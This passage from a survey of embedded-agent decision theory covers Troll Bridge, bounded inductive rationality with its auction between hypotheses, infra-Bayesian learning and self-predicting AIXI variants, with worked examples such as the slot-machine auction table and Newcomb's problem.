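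Ahrenbach objects to avoiding the problem by banning self-referential sentences, because people understand such sentences and advanced machines will too. The second and fourth conditions belong to every standard logic of this type, which leaves the third to give up, that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach proposes two replacement systems that avoid Löb's theorem.

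Such a logic justifies looseness better than an exception made only for the bridge, because the usual rules of belief are inconsistent for any agent that can think about itself in this way. But the logic alone wouldn't be enough for Demski's agents to cross. Their argument is about what PA proves, and all four conditions hold for provability in PA, whatever logic governs the agent's beliefs. To cross, an agent with one of the new logics would also have to stop treating a proof in PA as settling what to expect from crossing.

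## Testing strategies instead of forcing actions (2021–2026)

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes agents that judge advice only by its results. Such an agent would treat a proof that crossing the bridge leads to disaster as just another piece of advice. It has to test strategies whose predicted reward is higher than what it expects to earn, and it may go on ignoring such a strategy only if the strategy keeps earning less than predicted when tested. The theory has no chicken rule and doesn't make an agent try every action.

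The theory is for agents that can't calculate everything. Suppose one option pays 1 if a very remote binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise, and another option always pays 0.6. Standard Bayesian theory requires the agent to work out the digit, which is probably impossible in practice, so taking the 0.6 seems sensible.

Knowing every logical truth, including what its own program will choose, can also be a problem for an agent. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew it would take the 0.5 would see that the other option was worth 1 and take it. An agent that knew it would take the other option would see that it was worth nothing and take the 0.5. So no agent can know its own choice here and also choose the better option.

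### Promises, tests and records

The agent makes an endless series of decisions, each with a finite set of options and a reward between 0 and 1. In each round it picks an option and estimates the reward. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and estimates the reward for taking it. The agent considers some class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. The agent has to meet two conditions.

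- **No overestimation.** Add up the agent's estimates minus its actual rewards over the first T rounds and divide by T. As T grows, the result must not stay above zero by any fixed amount.
- **Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it does this infinitely often, it must also have tested the hypothesis by taking the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over all its tests so far. Over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit.

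Neither condition is enough alone. An agent that always estimated 0 would never overestimate, but it would reject every hypothesis that predicted a positive reward, including the reliable ones. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the hypothesis "take the 0.5 and expect 0.5" is always correct, so its record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.5, and to avoid overestimating, the agent must earn at least that much on average. The other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent takes the 0.5 in almost every round.

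A hypothesis can't make claims about options it doesn't recommend. In Garrabrant's 5-and-10 example, a rich trader kept the agent from taking the $10 by betting that taking it would pay nothing. Here, a pessimistic hypothesis can't stop the agent from testing another hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and promises a reward of $10.

### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the agent earns. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. A hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, but the total paid out per round shrinks to zero.

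Suppose the old slot machine pays 0.5 and the new one pays 0.2. One hypothesis recommends the old machine and promises 0.5, while the other recommends the new machine and promises 0.7. Both start with nothing and get an allowance of 1/n in round n. The old-machine hypothesis wins the tie in round 1.

| Round | Bid for old machine | Bid for new machine | Agent pulls | Reward | New-machine hypothesis's wealth afterwards |
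|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Old | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | New | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | New | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | New | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | New | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Old | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.57 | New | 0.2 | 0.34 |

The new-machine hypothesis soon runs short of money and must save about 0.3 in allowances before each further test. As the allowances shrink, the tests become rarer. They come in rounds 10, 14, 19, 26 and 35, and after that the round number grows by about 35 percent from one test to the next. The hypothesis gets 44 tests in the first million rounds, which cost the agent about 13 in total compared with always pulling the old machine. Its record falls by 0.5 with each test, so the agent is justified in rejecting it. If the new machine paid 0.7 instead, the hypothesis would earn back every bid and win every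 round from the second on.

The general proof is similar. No hypothesis can go into debt, so together they can't lose more than their allowances. This limits the agent's total overestimate, and the average overestimate per round shrinks to zero. If a hypothesis stopped winning, its allowances would accumulate until it could bid the full amount it promised. It would then win the next time it promised more than the agent's estimate.

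Promises also protect a good strategy from unfair tests. Suppose the agent chooses from a list of numbers each round and earns the number it picks. The strategy "pick the largest" would look bad if the agent tried it only when every number was small. But a hypothesis that recommends this strategy can promise less in those rounds, so the low earnings don't count against it.

### What these agents learn, and what it costs

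Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always pays at least a certain amount when the agent takes it, the agent eventually earns at least that much on average. The agent must be able to identify the option and calculate the amount efficiently. A similar result covers options with unpredictable payoffs. If nobody with the agent's computing power can predict remote digits of π better than chance, the agent learns to value a bet on such a digit at 0.5, so it chooses a payoff of 0.6 over the bet.

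The first result applies to Newcomb's Problem, here with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one, scaled to fit between 0 and 1. With a perfect predictor, the agent gets $10 every time it tests the hypothesis "take one box and expect $10", but only $1 every time it tests "take both and expect $11". It therefore learns to take one box, without needing to know why that works or what the other choice would have paid.

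The result depends on the predictor foreseeing the tests too. If the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and the agent takes one as a test, the opaque box is empty and the agent doesn't get the promised $10. Garrabrant's objection to ε-exploration therefore still applies when the agent tests strategies.

The agent's average reward may also be lower than the best option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this because minimizing regret can lead to worse results. In one of their examples, the first option pays ¼ plus half the probability that the agent takes it, and the second pays ¼ plus three-quarters of that same probability. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75, but its regret is 0.25 because the second would have paid 1. Always taking the second option eliminates the regret but earns only 0.25.

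Testing also takes more computing power than any single hypothesis uses. An agent can't belong to the class of programs it tests, because that class would then include a program that works out the agent's choice, recommends a different one and promises a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that program. With the auction, the agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses.

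The theory is no safer than forced exploration when there are traps. For every action, there is a simple hypothesis that recommends it and promises the maximum reward. Unless the agent already expects about that much, it has to keep testing this hypothesis, even if the action is fatal. Oesterheld and colleagues consider only the reward in the current round, so the theory gives the agent no reason to avoid an action that ruins its future rewards.

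### What several such agents can settle on

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two of these agents play a game against each other, each eventually averages at least its guaranteed payoff, which is the most it can be sure of getting from a single fixed move whatever the other player does. They also prove a folk theorem. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their guaranteed payoffs, there are agents that meet the two conditions and settle arbitrarily close to that pattern.

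In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. Two agents can keep cooperating as follows.

1. Both agents always estimate 1.5. In 90 percent of rounds, both cooperate and get 2.
2. In the other rounds, chosen at random, one agent tests every hypothesis that recommends a particular move and promises more than 1.5. The other agent defects.
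3. The testing agent gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. Every hypothesis it tests therefore falls short by at least 0.5, and its record falls without limit.
4. Each agent earns about 1.93 on average, which is more than its estimate, so neither overestimates.

The hypothesis "defect and expect 3" would be right in an ordinary round, but the agent tests it only when the other player is about to defect. In ordinary repeated games, players cooperate because they fear later punishment. These agents care only about the current round, and they cooperate because their tests of defection get bad results.

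The theorem doesn't predict cooperation, because agents that meet both conditions can also defect nearly all the time. The guarantee is weak in games where any fixed move can lose. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent could lose every round and still receive its guaranteed payoff, unless choosing randomly is one of its options.

### A troll that punishes tests

If the troll reacts only to inconsistencies in PA, these agents can cross the bridge. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1, the stream 0.5 and an explosion 0. PA is consistent, so crossing always yields 1, and an agent that considers a suitable hypothesis learns to cross in almost every round. A hypothesis that finds the Löbian proof can recommend the stream, but any reward it predicts above 0.5 would be too high.

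A troll can still target the tests. If an agent normally takes the stream and tests crossing only in randomly chosen rounds, the troll can blow up the bridge in those rounds. Every hypothesis that promises more than 0.5 for crossing then fails its tests, so the agent meets both conditions and never crosses by choice. The other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma example likewise makes hypotheses that recommend defecting fail their tests.

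The auction makes this harder because it has no separate test rounds. The winning hypothesis is tested while it controls the agent, so a troll would need some other way to tell a test from an ordinary crossing. But the two conditions don't require an auction, and an agent that the troll keeps off the bridge still counts as rational under the theory.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesian learning also avoids describing the whole world, but by making hypotheses less specific. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes it as Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reinforcement learning for cases where the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. While an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can allow a set of probability distributions. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest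 worst-case expected reward over that set.

For example, the new machine might pay either 0.9 or 0.4, by a rule too complicated for the learner to work out. The learner could hypothesize only that the chance of 0.9 is always at least 40 percent. If that is true, it can count on an average of at least 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6 without knowing the rule, which beats the old machine's 0.5. The aim is that if one of the learner's hypotheses is true in this limited sense, the learner eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis implies it can.

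This helps an agent that is part of the world it studies. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent needs more computing power than its hypotheses, so it is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". An agent that heard a prediction of its own choice might also do the opposite. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave such questions open and still use what it knows.

An infra-Bayesian agent isn't forced to explore, so it explores only when the information seems worth having. Planning for the worst case can therefore cause lock-in. If a hypothesis allows that one pull of the new machine could stop all payments, the worst-case payoff from pulling it is close to zero, and an agent that relies on that hypothesis won't try it.

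Kosoy argued in the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that the absence of traps is enough for such agents to learn. In the simplest case, time is divided into episodes that don't affect one another, and there are finitely many hypotheses. The agent can treat each hypothesis as a slot machine and use Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandit problems in which an adversary may set the payoffs. Exp3's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks to zero. Kosoy also pointed to a regret bound from game theory that covers environments where an agent's actions affect its later situations.

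These guarantees are harder to get for richer sets of hypotheses. Kosoy said in 2021 that even ordinary Bayesian learning had practical algorithms with proven bounds only for simple classes, such as environments with few situations. For some large classes, including all short programs with a fixed polynomial time limit, no practical algorithm can exist. She hoped to find a useful class in between, and suspected that one exists because deep learning works on many different problems. The infra-Bayesian agent that researchers implemented in 2026 was still limited to small bandit and Newcomb-like problems.

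### Whether Troll Bridge applies to agents without logic

Demski wrote in his post that infra-Bayesian learning doesn't "respect logic", and that it wasn't clear how to make it do so. Kosoy asked for a simple problem in which an agent would fail because of this. Demski had none to offer, but explained that respecting logic means giving probability 1 to whatever is provable, at least by short proofs, or giving probability 0 to contradictions. He didn't know how to set up an interesting Troll Bridge for an agent without this property. In the obvious translation, the troll punishes exploration, and that version fails his tests for a real Troll Bridge.

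He did think that leaving logic out makes a theory less informative. A very capable learner would presumably reason logically even if its learning algorithm never mentions logic, and one could then ask how that reasoning leads it to cross the bridge. In a later reply, he said that an inductor that starts with no logic seems to avoid the problem, but becomes vulnerable if it comes to believe strongly in something like PA. The same worry applies to any learner that bases its choices on logic learned from experience.

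Kosoy handles mathematics by giving a learner access to a computer and letting it treat the results of programs as observations. Uncertainty about a calculation then becomes uncertainty about part of the environment. She suggested studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of the logic of provability, but didn't know what the result would be.

They also disagreed about what makes beliefs rational. In logical induction, the standard for an agent's beliefs is whether traders could exploit them. Kosoy asked why this should matter if nobody in the agent's environment can make those trades, and argued that standards for beliefs should come from what helps the agent get rewards. Demski agreed that this was a weakness, but defended logical induction's standard because it leads to many properties that seem desirable for other reasons. On Kosoy's view, a learner that reliably crosses the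 bridge has solved the problem, but Demski would still want to know what was wrong with the proof.

### Universal agents that predict their own actions

Researchers have also tried to model AIXI as part of its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions in the same way as its observations and rewards.

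This makes the agent's choices count as evidence. Suppose joint AIXI considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, the agent has a 90 percent chance of pressing a button, and pressing it gives a reward of 1. Under the second, the agent has a 10 percent chance of pressing it, and pressing it gives no reward. When joint AIXI considers pressing the button, it raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90 percent, so it expects a reward of 0.9. Ordinary AIXI would leave both hypotheses at 50 percent and expect 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe joint AIXI's beliefs as a kind of evidential decision theory.

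Predicting its own actions can make the agent worse at predicting everything else. In one simple environment, each reward equals the action the agent has just chosen, 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably certain of the next reward.

No computer program could produce those sequences, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses them. Joint AIXI's own policy might never produce them, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would learn to behave well in practice. They also found a partial fix. The usual universal predictor leaves some probability unassigned because some of its programs may stop producing output. If the predictor rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, it eventually predicts any deterministic computable environment correctly,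 whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with real randomness.

Two other designs avoid the problem by including the agent's own behaviour among the possibilities it considers. Reflective AIXI does this with an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and it plans only one step ahead. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI is an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate it increasingly well over time. But it assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would reason about improving itself.

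*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies self-prediction to groups of agents. Each agent predicts both its observations and its own actions, so it has to learn about itself as part of the world. This lets it draw conclusions about other agents that run similar algorithms, much as a program in a Prisoner's Dilemma might expect its twin to choose as it does. The framework allows agents to cooperate in ways that agents modelled as separate from their environment can't, and its idealized agents can form consistent predictions of one another.
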